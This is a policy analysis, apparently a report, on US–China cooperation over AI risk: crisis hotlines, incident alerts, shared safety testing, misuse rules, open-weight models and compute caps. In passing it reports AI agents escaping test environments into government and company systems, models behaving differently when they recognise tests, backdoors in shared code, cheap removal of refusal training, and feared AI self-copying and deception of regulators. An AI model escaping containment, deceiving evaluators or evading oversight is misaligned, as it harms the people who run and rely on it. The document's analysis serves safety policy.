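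The United States and the Soviet Union first used their hotline in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and American aircraft took off towards it while Soviet ships were nearby. Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the planes were going to help the ship, not to join the war. The United States or China would use an AI alert in much the same way, to explain a worrying event before the other side settled on its own explanation.

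In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. They also agreed to report signs of interference with their missile warning systems. This agreement is probably the best model for deciding which AI incidents should trigger a warning, because it covers events that could cause a war if misunderstood.

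The nuclear risk reduction centres, which opened in Washington and Moscow in 1988, made such messages routine. Their staff work around the clock and exchange notices of missile launches and other treaty information in fixed formats. They exchanged more than 25,000 notices under the last treaty on long-range nuclear weapons before Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Even during the war in Ukraine, Russia said it would keep announcing ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. A State Department official directs the American centre, with a serving military officer as deputy. Elmgren and Koh suggest copying this arrangement for AI, with a deputy from CAISI.

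The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement worked differently, by regulating conduct. American and Soviet ships had been dangerously provoking each other, and the agreement barred them from simulating attacks by pointing guns or missiles at the other side. The two navies met every year to review what had gone wrong. Dangerous encounters became less common, and the meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. But the agreement didn't help when a government wanted a confrontation. In 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea.

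These arrangements lasted partly because the people who ran them had regular work to do. Officers who exchanged notices every week knew their counterparts before any crisis began. But the Soviet Union also wanted the arrangements, and its officials generally answered.

### The calls Beijing did not take

China's record with hotlines is worse. The US–China presidential hotline dates from 1998, and the Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries dates from 2008. Elmgren and Koh list four crises in which these lines failed.

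| Crisis | Line available | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1999: American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade | Presidential hotline | The call went unanswered |
| 2001: an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan | Presidential hotline | The call went unanswered |
| 2022: the Speaker of the US House visited Taiwan | Defense Telephone Link | China left it idle and cancelled several military talks |
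| 2023: the United States shot down a Chinese balloon | Defense Telephone Link | China left it idle |

In 2001 the two countries also had a maritime safety agreement, which they had signed three years earlier to prevent this kind of collision. The South China Morning Post says the crisis exposed the agreement's limits.

Chinese officials rarely speak to foreigners in a crisis before the leadership has decided what happened and what to say about it, so calls can go unanswered even when the lines work. They also refuse calls as a protest. After the balloon incident, China's Defence Ministry said it had refused a call because Washington had not created the right atmosphere. Some Chinese officials oppose crisis lines altogether, comparing them to seat belts for speeding drivers, because they think the lines would encourage American ships and aircraft to come closer to China.

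Beijing's willingness to set up a line is therefore weak evidence that it will answer. War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, notes that China has routinely negotiated new crisis links after a confrontation, including the presidential hotline after the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996. The defence link took years to agree, and a caller must give 48 hours' notice before using it.

Crisis communication between the two militaries has worked at least once. In October 2020 American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared a US attack, so General Mark Milley, the top American officer, called his Chinese counterpart to say that none was coming. Chinese officials took the call, perhaps because nobody had yet been humiliated or killed.

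The failures of 1999, 2001 and 2023 are also less discouraging for AI alerts than they look, because Washington wanted a conversation, which one side can refuse. An alert can be a written message, which does some good as soon as a competent person reads it, even if the reply takes two days. Negotiators should therefore start with a text link like the one the risk reduction centres use and add a telephone line later.

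### The military memorandum

The two militaries promised in September to sign their memorandum on crisis communications "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and China's defence minister, Dong Jun, had agreed the previous November that they needed channels to "deconflict and de-escalate" problems, as the American military magazine The Watch reported.

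Officials from both militaries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The American account, in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), says they discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate. The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026), refers to avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation. Neither account mentions anything being signed. According to a summary in the Russian magazine Profile, the South China Morning Post reported in mid-November that the two sides were trying to finish before the Shenzhen summit but that divisions within the US administration had slowed the talks.

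The summit passed without an announcement. Officers from both countries held their annual maritime safety talks in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, and China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) does not mention the memorandum either. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced signing it.

Signing the memorandum would be welcome but might not change much. In August 2017 the two countries' top officers signed an agreement on direct talks between their staffs. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2017) described it as a tool for "crisis mitigation". The Chinese signatory, Fang Fenghui, lost his post within weeks, and the agreement did not keep the military lines working in 2022 or 2023. The memorandum would be more useful if it shortened the 48 hours' notice or named officers who must answer calls.

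Military contacts are also usually the first that Beijing cuts. Within days of the Lima statement on nuclear weapons in November 2024, China's defence minister declined to meet his American counterpart, as Robertson (2024) reported in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*. Elmgren and Koh therefore want civilian agencies to run the AI channel. That makes sense for an accident at a company, but a civilian office would know little about a drone that had fired on a ship. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, would adapt the existing defence lines for such cases. Having both a civilian and a military line seems better than having only one, provided each office knows how to pass a misdirected message to the other.

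### When an agent leaves its test environment

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and entered other systems. In June an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for health statistics, though OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached records tied to individual patients. In another case, Xiao writes, an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain it.

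The Australian incident would probably not have triggered an alert to Beijing, because it endangered nobody's life, needed no large-scale response and did not affect China. OpenAI and Washington owed Canberra an explanation.

Suppose instead that the agent had entered a health ministry server in Beijing. Chinese security staff would see something probing a government network at machine speed from American addresses. The damage would still be small, so the case would not meet Elmgren and Koh's definition of an incident, although they also say the channel should cover "unintended cross-border effects". Under the misreading test, Washington should alert Beijing at once.

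A useful first message could be short. It would give the time the activity began, the addresses it came from, the Chinese systems the agent had reached, whether the agent had copied anything, whether the company had stopped it, and whom to contact. It could leave out the model's name and abilities, how it got out of its test environment, and how the company noticed the activity.

The hardest decision is what to say about the security flaw that let the agent in. China would need to know about it to repair its server. But if American systems had the same flaw, Chinese intelligence could use the warning to break into them. The first message could list the machines to disconnect, and details of the flaw could follow once the software's maker had a fix.

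Chinese officials might not believe a US message that an AI incident was an accident, because a government caught spying would say the same. They already have reasons to be suspicious. China's national vulnerability database has described a flaw in Anthropic's Claude as a backdoor, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. Americans would be just as suspicious of such a message from China. According to AsiaOne, the day after the Shenzhen summit Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks.

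Washington could make the message more believable by including information that a spy would want to keep secret. An intelligence agency that has broken into a ministry does not normally hand over a list of the machines it controls. If the list was complete, Chinese engineers could check it against their own records and remove the agent. The list would not prove that the message was true, since an agency might give up one way in to protect a better one.

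Timing would matter as much. If a warning arrived even a day after China discovered the intrusion, it would look like an excuse rather than candour. California's 15-day reporting deadline would be far too long, and so would a week of argument between the Treasury and Commerce. OpenAI would have to tell Washington within hours, before it fully understood the incident, and both governments would have to accept that some initial warnings will be wrong.

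### Getting officials to send and to answer

Companies test their agents by trying to make them misbehave, so they see alarming behaviour all the time. Washington would need to pass on few enough cases that Chinese officials kept reading them, but enough that both sides had practised before a serious one came. Elmgren and Koh propose three tiers of use and a standard form, based on existing ways of classifying AI incidents such as the OECD's. They also want regular exchanges outside emergencies.

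In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution proposes starting with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents of concern, including cases that are already public. The Australian case would be a good one to practise on. Each side could fill in the same form and compare the results, which would show whether both understood "serious" in the same way.

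**Propaganda and intelligence.** Beijing could publish an American alert as proof that American companies are reckless, and members of Congress could do the same with a Chinese one. A promise of confidentiality would help, as would the risk that a government that published one alert would not receive another. Each side could also study the other's alerts to learn how well the other's companies monitor their models. A fixed form would limit this, because officials who answer only the agreed questions are less likely to reveal something by accident.

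A government could also abuse the channel by calling a real attack an accident. The other government might believe this once, but would not believe it about a series of similar attacks. Godek and Elmgren want the two sides to review each incident in a standing dialogue modelled on the military maritime talks. The two sides could use those reviews to ask why similar incidents kept happening.

Test calls and joint exercises can do much to prevent warnings from going unsent or unanswered. A monthly test would show whether the line worked and whether someone answered at night. An exercise with an invented incident would show who had the authority to send a message, without exposing any real system. If one side stopped answering the tests, the other would learn about the problem before a crisis.

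Neither measure can make a government admit to something embarrassing. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, Soviet leaders had a working hotline to Washington but told the outside world nothing for two days, until Swedish monitors detected the radiation. A government is therefore most likely to use the channel when the other side would find out anyway, as with an AI agent inside the other side's networks, and least likely to use it when it hopes to keep the incident secret, for example after a theft of model weights.

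American politics should not be much of an obstacle. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", but a voluntary warning line would not impose rules on either country. Elmgren and Koh are more worried that Beijing will ask for concessions in return for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. They think the best protection is for both governments to fear AI accidents about equally, so that neither sees the channel as a favour to the other.

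## Sharing safety tests and keeping dangerous AI from third parties

Besides incident alerts, which go out after something has gone wrong, many researchers want the two governments to compare how they test models before release and to stop their own companies' models from helping criminals and terrorists. Bessent has named both as aims of the AI dialogue, but neither is in the September texts.

People call these commitments feasible mainly because neither country gains an advantage over the other if a terrorist makes a pathogen. Foreign Affairs' *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026) makes this case for cooperation and safety standards. It names engineered pathogens, autonomous attacks on infrastructure and deepfakes as dangers that cross borders.

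*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) recommends a more modest approach, "AI safety in parallel". MacCarthy and Schonander take this to mean that each country adopts safeguards for its own reasons and tells the other what it has learned. A country that would adopt safeguards anyway has little reason to cheat, but the exchange cannot make either government do anything it doesn't already want to do.

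| Commitment | What the two sides would exchange | What could leak | What would be a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of test methods | Procedures, perhaps scores | Ways to get more out of a model | Passing on false information |
| Common definitions | A list of dangerous abilities and the level at which each becomes unacceptable | How close each side's models are to that level | Releasing a model above the level without the agreed safeguards |
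| Joint safety research | Data, code and researchers' time | Methods that also make models more capable | Sabotage, such as a hidden backdoor in shared code |
| Parallel rules on misuse | The rules themselves and warnings about offenders | Unrepaired software flaws, methods of detection | Failing to make or enforce the rules |

### Where the two countries' concerns overlap

For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) read 30 Chinese and 14 American government and company documents in their original languages. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own public. They tagged 430 passages by the risk or type of rule discussed, then rated the overlap between the countries.

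| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users cannot see how a system works; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting outside groups |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity, bias, unexplainable decisions, failure in unusual conditions | Model evaluations, adversarial testing, outside audits, licensing, watermarks |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure, liability, limits on inputs such as compute, pilot schemes |

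The United States and China agree most strongly about ordinary product quality. On the dangers that matter most for security, they use similar words but often mean different things. Siddiqui and colleagues still recommend that the two governments discuss tests for security-related AI abilities and ways to keep advanced AI from non-state actors, and that they leave reliability to technical standards bodies.

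The study is a weak guide to what the US government wants now. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from nine executive branch documents, and Trump revoked the most prominent of these, Biden's 2023 order on AI, in January 2025. The researchers also point out that the topics with common ground are not necessarily the most valuable ones to discuss.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers whether cooperation might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose other secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm. The 22 researchers judged, from reasoning rather than measurement, that it would be easier to cooperate on verification research and writing shared protocols than on shared infrastructure and evaluations.

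One study recommends testing as a topic for governments and the other places it among the harder areas, but they mostly refer to different activities. Two governments can agree on a protocol for what a good test should cover without running a test together. A joint test, unlike a protocol, gives a rival access to models and equipment.

### Exchanging test methods

To test a model thoroughly for a dangerous ability, testers first remove its safeguards and give it good tools and instructions, to see the most it can do. They then restore the safeguards and try to get around them, a practice known as red-teaming.

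The first part is more sensitive. In 2022 researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers to many problems, and developers have since built step-by-step reasoning into their models. A government that shared its latest methods of this kind could therefore help its rival build better models as well as test them. Test questions can also reveal sensitive information, since a hacking test may show which systems the testers worry about and a biology test may list the steps that a weapon-maker has to get right. Bucknall and colleagues add that a numerical score gives anyone who wants a dangerous model a target to work towards.

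The two sides could avoid most of this by exchanging the outline of a test while keeping the questions secret. The outline would cover which abilities the testers examine, how they remove safeguards, how many attempts they allow and who grades the answers. MacCarthy and Schonander would start with cyberattacks, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure.

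China would probably learn more about testing for weapons-related abilities, because its evaluators have concentrated on other things. The United States would benefit if Chinese developers tested their models better, since anyone can download many of them. It would also learn about its rival. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials think the talks offer insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities.

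The two governments could check whether their testing methods agree by each testing the same two openly released models, one Chinese and one American, and comparing the scores. Neither would need access to the other's secret models. If one side rated a model dangerous and the other rated it safe, they would have a specific disagreement to discuss. Friendly governments already tried this in November 2024, when several countries' AI safety institutes jointly tested one of Meta's open Llama models to see how far their results differed.

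Sharing results for unreleased models would be much harder. *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition* distinguishes agreeing on common tests, where each side keeps its results, from also sharing the results, which would probably require invasive checks. It cites Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University, who says that data for monitoring safety is hard to tell apart from data that helps development. Even American companies find such exchanges awkward. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models in 2025, and in 2026 they nearly agreed to stress-test them, according to *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

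At a Brookings event in October, Sheehan suggested some subjects that seem safer to discuss, China Daily reported, including how to test a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, and how to build a sandbox, a closed test environment, that can contain a capable agent. Neither country gains when the other's agent escapes, and agents did escape from American companies' test environments in 2026. The two sides could exchange general designs without describing the particular sandbox that OpenAI or DeepSeek uses.

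### Defining a dangerous capability

In the documents that Siddiqui and colleagues read, American officials mostly asked how much a model adds to what a person could do with the internet alone. Chinese evaluators were more likely to ask whether the model produced forbidden content. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, listed hazardous chemicals under content security, along with gambling and pornography.

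These approaches can give opposite results. A model fails a content test if it recites a textbook passage about a nerve agent, even though the reader could have found the passage in a library. Help working out why an experiment keeps failing could be far more useful to a terrorist, yet a model may give it without using any forbidden words.

The added help, which researchers call uplift, can matter even when any one plot will probably fail. Suppose 100 groups independently try to make a pathogen, each with a 0.1% chance of success. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. If a model raises each group's chance to 1%, the probability rises to about 63%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a test should measure success rates with and without the model instead of counting harmful answers.

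Chinese standards have moved unevenly towards the American concern. A 2024 draft from the standards committee TC260 mentioned using AI to create chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft dropped it. In September 2025 the committee published a broader safety framework that listed loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a risk. A common definition is therefore more realistic now than when Siddiqui and colleagues collected their documents.

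Agreeing on a level would still be harder than agreeing on a list. A low level, such as any measurable help to a novice, might cover many existing models, and a high one might have no effect for years. Each side would also use the level its rival proposed to guess how close the rival's best model had come to it. The two could begin with descriptions that contain no numbers, such as "the model lets someone without laboratory training complete a step that normally needs an expert." Testers would then have to work out what evidence would show that a model fits the description.

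An agreed level would also make clear what counts as a breach, which a general promise to prevent misuse does not. If the governments published the test outline, outsiders could check any model that a company had released, but not those it kept private.

### Joint research and the unofficial dialogues

Researchers in the two countries already work together on AI. Bucknall and colleagues found that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common home of foreign co-authors on American researchers' AI safety papers, although most of those papers had no foreign co-author. A government programme could build on this collaboration, but it could also discourage some of it if it attracted security reviews to work that now goes unnoticed.

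The best subjects for cooperation are those where research makes AI safer without making it much more useful. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union, because a lock on a Soviet warhead made Americans safer and the early designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. The closest match in AI may be protection for model weights. Neither country wants criminals to steal them, and engineers could develop common standards for storing them without revealing how any company guards its own.

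Scientists have been more explicit than governments about what they fear. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in 2023, bring together senior Western and Chinese researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes from their statements. In 2023 the participants called for coordinated global action and asked leading developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In 2024 they warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". In their Beijing statement that year, they also proposed red lines that AI should not cross, including copying itself without permission and deceiving its regulators.

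These statements are evidence that Chinese and Western scientists can agree on firm wording, but weak evidence of what their governments would agree to. The participants choose to attend, and most were already worried. No government has to follow their recommendations, and no leading developer is known to spend a third of its research budget on safety. The statements are mainly useful for showing officials which proposals scientists on the other side will accept. Siddiqui and colleagues think the two governments could build on them to agree which dangers to test for, and would use unofficial dialogues to explore less settled ideas, such as registering models or using AI to test other AI.

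Kyle Chan of Brookings said at the October event that the official dialogue matters because it gives Chinese participants a "green light from the top". Without that approval, a Chinese scientist who explains a testing problem to Americans takes a personal risk. Official and unofficial talks are therefore both needed, since officials can make it safe for scientists to discuss what officials do not understand.

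### Biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud

Parallel rules on misuse would protect both countries only as well as the less careful one enforced them. If criminals can choose among ten equally capable models and only one lacks effective safeguards, they will use that one. Each government therefore has good reason to care about the other's rules, and some reason to share what it knows about making them work.

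The rules could require companies that sell access to a model to block dangerous requests, verify their customers' identities and close the accounts of offenders. The companies could also warn each other about new ways to bypass safeguards, though other criminals can learn from published methods, and a Chinese company might not want to tell an American rival how someone bypassed its safeguards. A single crime committed with a model should not count as a breach of the agreement, because no safeguard stops all misuse. Washington or Beijing would break the agreement if it let a company sell access to a dangerous model without safeguards, or ignored evidence that a company had done so.

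China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* counts about two dozen frontier laboratories in the two countries and argues that the small number makes rules possible now, before commercial networks spread. This may be too optimistic about misuse, because a criminal can use a model that is good enough but behind the frontier, and more developers can supply one as the technology gets cheaper.

Biological weapons are the most promising subject for cooperation. Both countries have joined the treaty that bans them, and an epidemic would spread across borders. Governments can also add safeguards outside the AI model. Many companies that make DNA to order voluntarily check each order against known dangerous sequences and refuse suspicious customers. If both countries required every seller to do this, a terrorist would have trouble getting the material even with an unsafe model. Chinese and American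 scientists have worked together in this area before, when Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins University produced guidelines for the conduct of biologists in 2021 with an international association of science academies.

Cyberattacks are harder to address because both governments carry them out. A rule against helping "non-state actors" depends on officials being able to tell criminals from spies, which is difficult because Chinese agencies use private contractors. In November 2025 Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 organisations. Beijing rejects such accusations, so even if the two governments agreed on the rule, they might dispute almost every case.

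Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that experts see shared weaknesses in cybersecurity as an area for cooperation. Banks and hospitals in both countries use some of the same software, so criminals who exploit a flaw in it can harm both countries. But telling the other side about an unrepaired flaw is dangerous. Since 2021 China has required companies to report new flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and American officials fear that Chinese intelligence uses the reports. The two sides could safely exchange finished repairs and general advice on finding flaws.

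Fraud may be the easiest place to start, although it gets less attention. Criminals use AI to imitate voices and write convincing messages, and they rob people in both countries, often from compounds in Southeast Asia. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University includes AI-enabled fraud in her list of subjects for cooperation, according to aisafetychina. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting already lists telecommunications fraud, along with drugs, among the two countries' fields of cooperation. Police could extend that work to AI-enabled fraud without revealing anything about frontier models. This would not directly help prevent a pandemic, but it would show whether each side acts on the other's warnings.

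### Who can test and who can speak for the government

The people who understand model testing are mostly not the people who can make promises about it.

| Body | Can it test frontier models? | Can it speak for its government? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, in the US Commerce Department | Yes, if companies agree | On technical matters |
| US national laboratories | Yes, with classified knowledge of weapons | No |
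| US Treasury | No | Yes, it leads the talks |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | It makes companies test their models and file the results | On domestic rules |
| CAICT | Yes, it runs its own safety tests | No |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Some of its members can | Not with any clear authority |
| China's commerce and foreign ministries | No | Yes |

The China AI Safety and Development Association is China's closest equivalent to a national AI safety institute. Universities, state laboratories and think tanks set it up in early 2025, mainly to represent China in discussions abroad. When it was founded, it had no power to require companies to submit models. CAISI in the US doesn't have that power either, so neither country's testers could promise to show the other an unreleased model.

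American law is another obstacle. In March 2025 the US government blacklisted the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of the institutions behind the association. An American company would probably need a licence to give it unpublished technology, even for a safety test. Officials could limit exchanges to published methods or license particular exchanges, but they would have to arrange this before the first meeting. China is also outside the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, where testers from friendly countries have learned to work together since November 2024.

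The 2024 Geneva talks show how easily delegations can be mismatched. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Washington sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted to trade. Asia Society, however, found that both delegations lacked technical capacity. In both accounts, the Chinese side was not equipped for a technical discussion.

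In a workable arrangement, Bessent and his Chinese counterpart would approve a short list of subjects, and named testers would then meet every few months without them. The testers would report back but could not agree to anything beyond the list. CAISI is the obvious American choice. Beijing would have to decide whether to send people from CAICT, which has testing experience, the association, which has better contacts abroad, or both.

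### Models that anyone can download

Most of the safeguards described so far depend on the developer running the model on its own computers, where it can watch for misuse and close accounts. Once the developer publishes a model's weights, it can do neither. Users can also undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. In 2023 researchers did this to a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. The developer can publish a safer version later, but nobody has to switch to it.

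Restricting open-weight models would mostly affect China, because its developers lead in them. MacCarthy and Schonander explain that Chinese companies publish their models to spread their technology at home and abroad, so Beijing would see pressure to stop as an attempt to hold back its industry. It would have some justification, because a ban on releasing powerful weights would formally apply to both countries but barely affect Anthropic, which keeps its weights secret. Washington doesn't restrict its own open models either. A 2024 report from the Biden administration advised against doing so, and Trump's 2025 AI plan praised their "geostrategic value".

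The best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by about half a year in hacking skill, so defenders have some time to prepare after a closed model demonstrates a new capability. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company would not release the model publicly. It gave selected organisations access so they could repair their systems, and the group has since grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries. None was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. MacCarthy and Schonander think the subject is now too sensitive in Washington even to put on the agenda. American companies could still send Chinese software makers details of the repairs their products need, which would protect everyone who uses the software without sharing the model.

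A developer can also make an open model safer before releasing it. Testers can retrain a copy to see how dangerous it can become, as OpenAI did before it published open weights in August 2025. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute filtered out text related to biological threats. Their models then resisted extensive retraining on such text and lost little general ability. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user provides, and it is hard to filter out hacking skill without also losing programming skill.

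Companies could wait between offering a model online and publishing its weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. A fixed delay would give testers time to find a serious problem while the company could still withdraw the model. Chinese developers attract users partly by releasing models quickly, so they would be more likely to accept a delay of a few weeks than one of six months.

If a company released a model's weights in breach of such a rule, neither government could undo the release. An American threat to respond would work only if Beijing cared about the response before the weights went out and was willing to use its power over the company. China's draft export controls are lenient toward open-source releases, which suggests that Beijing does not yet see them as a danger to itself. If a Chinese open-weight model helped someone attack a Chinese hospital, that might change Beijing's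 view faster than any American argument.

For now, Beijing seems unlikely to accept more than joint work on methods for making open models harder to misuse. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend this work, and American developers of open models need such methods too.

### Three suspicions about the talks

Some sceptics say safety research speeds up AI development. They can point to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers valued this method for making models follow human wishes, but it also made chatbots much more useful. Bucknall and colleagues accept the problem, but it doesn't apply equally to all safety research. Filtering out dangerous biology makes a model slightly less capable, and a common format for describing tests has no effect on capability. Negotiators can leave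 training methods out of an agreement and still include other safety work.

A second suspicion is that China talks to gain access to American technology. Chinese delegates used the Geneva talks to complain about export controls, and a Chinese think tank asked for Mythos. Lim and Kok describe American accusations of AI theft as one source of mistrust. Joint testing could add to that mistrust, because a developer can train its own model on a stronger model's answers. A few thousand test answers would add little to what anyone can collect from a public service, but a long exercise on an unreleased model would be a real risk. The request for Mythos is weak evidence of bad faith, since any government would like to find the flaws in its own systems before others do. The suspicion is a good reason to keep unreleased models and chips out of the exchange, but not to refuse to discuss published methods.

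Some in Beijing suspect that the United States is using the talks to lock in its lead. Bessent has done much to encourage that suspicion. When he announced the talks in May, he called keeping the lead "of utmost importance" (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). AsiaOne reported that in November he told American laboratories to maintain it as the best defence against Chinese models. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that place "some constraints" on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Chinese officials who read that would expect China to bear more of the burden. Cai's insistence on reciprocity reflects the same worry.

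Washington could answer this suspicion more convincingly by testing American models than by offering assurances. It could start with open-weight models, publish the results even if they were embarrassing, and let Chinese testers criticise the method. Beijing could do the same with Chinese models such as Kimi or DeepSeek.

Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* argues that narrow safety deals between hostile powers will not be enough, and that security will require close economic, scientific and cultural ties through which each country learns informally what the other is doing. Those ties would help, but they would take years to rebuild, and chip controls and car bans are now cutting them. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, favors a narrower aim. At the Brookings event, he rejected arms control as a model for now because the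 two countries see the risks differently and lack the data needed to negotiate it. An exchange on testing could supply some of that data.

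## Limits on AI development and how compliance could be checked

Warning lines and shared tests leave each country free to build whatever it likes. The most demanding proposals would cap the size of training runs, halt the race for superintelligence, or restrict the use of AI to improve AI. A government that secretly broke such a limit might gain a much stronger model than its rival, so each side would need verification, a way to check that the other is complying. Researchers have designed many verification methods, mostly based on tracking chips, but the two governments have not tried the technical methods on each other.

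### What the proposals would forbid

A compute cap bans any training run that takes more than a set number of arithmetic operations. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) set out a draft modelled partly on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Later proposals differ by a factor of a thousand over where to set the cap, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compared eight proposals. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* and Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* would ban runs above 10²⁷ operations and license those above 10²⁵. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban everything above 10²⁵, which would have ruled out GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so today's largest runs are probably near or above even the loosest of these caps.

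*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the lowest cap, 10²⁴ operations. Under this plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops AI from becoming more capable until scientists know how to make superintelligence safe, which could take decades. People could keep using existing models. The coalition would have to approve any training run above 10²² operations, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. It would also ban research into better general-purpose training methods.

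All four work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. They think even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the plan, though they admit that it would give up the American lead and risk leaking secrets. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that somebody else would catch up in a couple of years if only the two countries stopped. The case for the plan depends on how likely one thinks extinction is, and experts disagree widely about that.

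A narrower option is to limit AI that improves AI. If AI systems did most of the research behind their successors, progress could become too fast for anyone to test the results. On 12 September 2026, Amodei of Anthropic called for a global slowdown. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities" of models, he wrote (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). He also asked for independent auditors and international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports Amodei's warning that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months.

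A slowdown of this kind is harder to define than a compute cap. A treaty could require human approval before AI agents run large experiments, or limit the compute those agents can use. But an agent that repairs a company's training code is doing much the same work as one that repairs a bank's payment system. Negotiators would have to agree on which programming counts as AI research, and inspectors would have to be able to distinguish it from other programming.

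### What Washington and Beijing have said

Neither government has publicly endorsed a compute cap or a halt. Trump responded to the chief executives by blaming "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Bessent wants American companies to keep their lead. Beijing sounds more open. Xi says AI must always remain under human control and Wang Yi wants global rules, but neither has named a limit China would accept on its own models.

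Outside analysts were doubtful too. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thought the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) advised readers not to expect one from the two presidents, but not to rule it out. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to at least discuss a slowdown in September. The passages on AI that the two governments published that month do not mention one.

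Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They want Washington to be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a deal that binds both countries. Their premise is convincing, but the threat is risky because Beijing could withhold rare earths again if throttling meant tighter controls on chips.

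### Deterrence without an agreement

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think the great powers may restrain each other without a signed agreement. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they predict that a country that sees its rival getting close to superintelligence will sabotage the project, starting with spying and covert hacking, and that it might go as far as bombing data centres. If both countries expect this, neither has much to gain from racing for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

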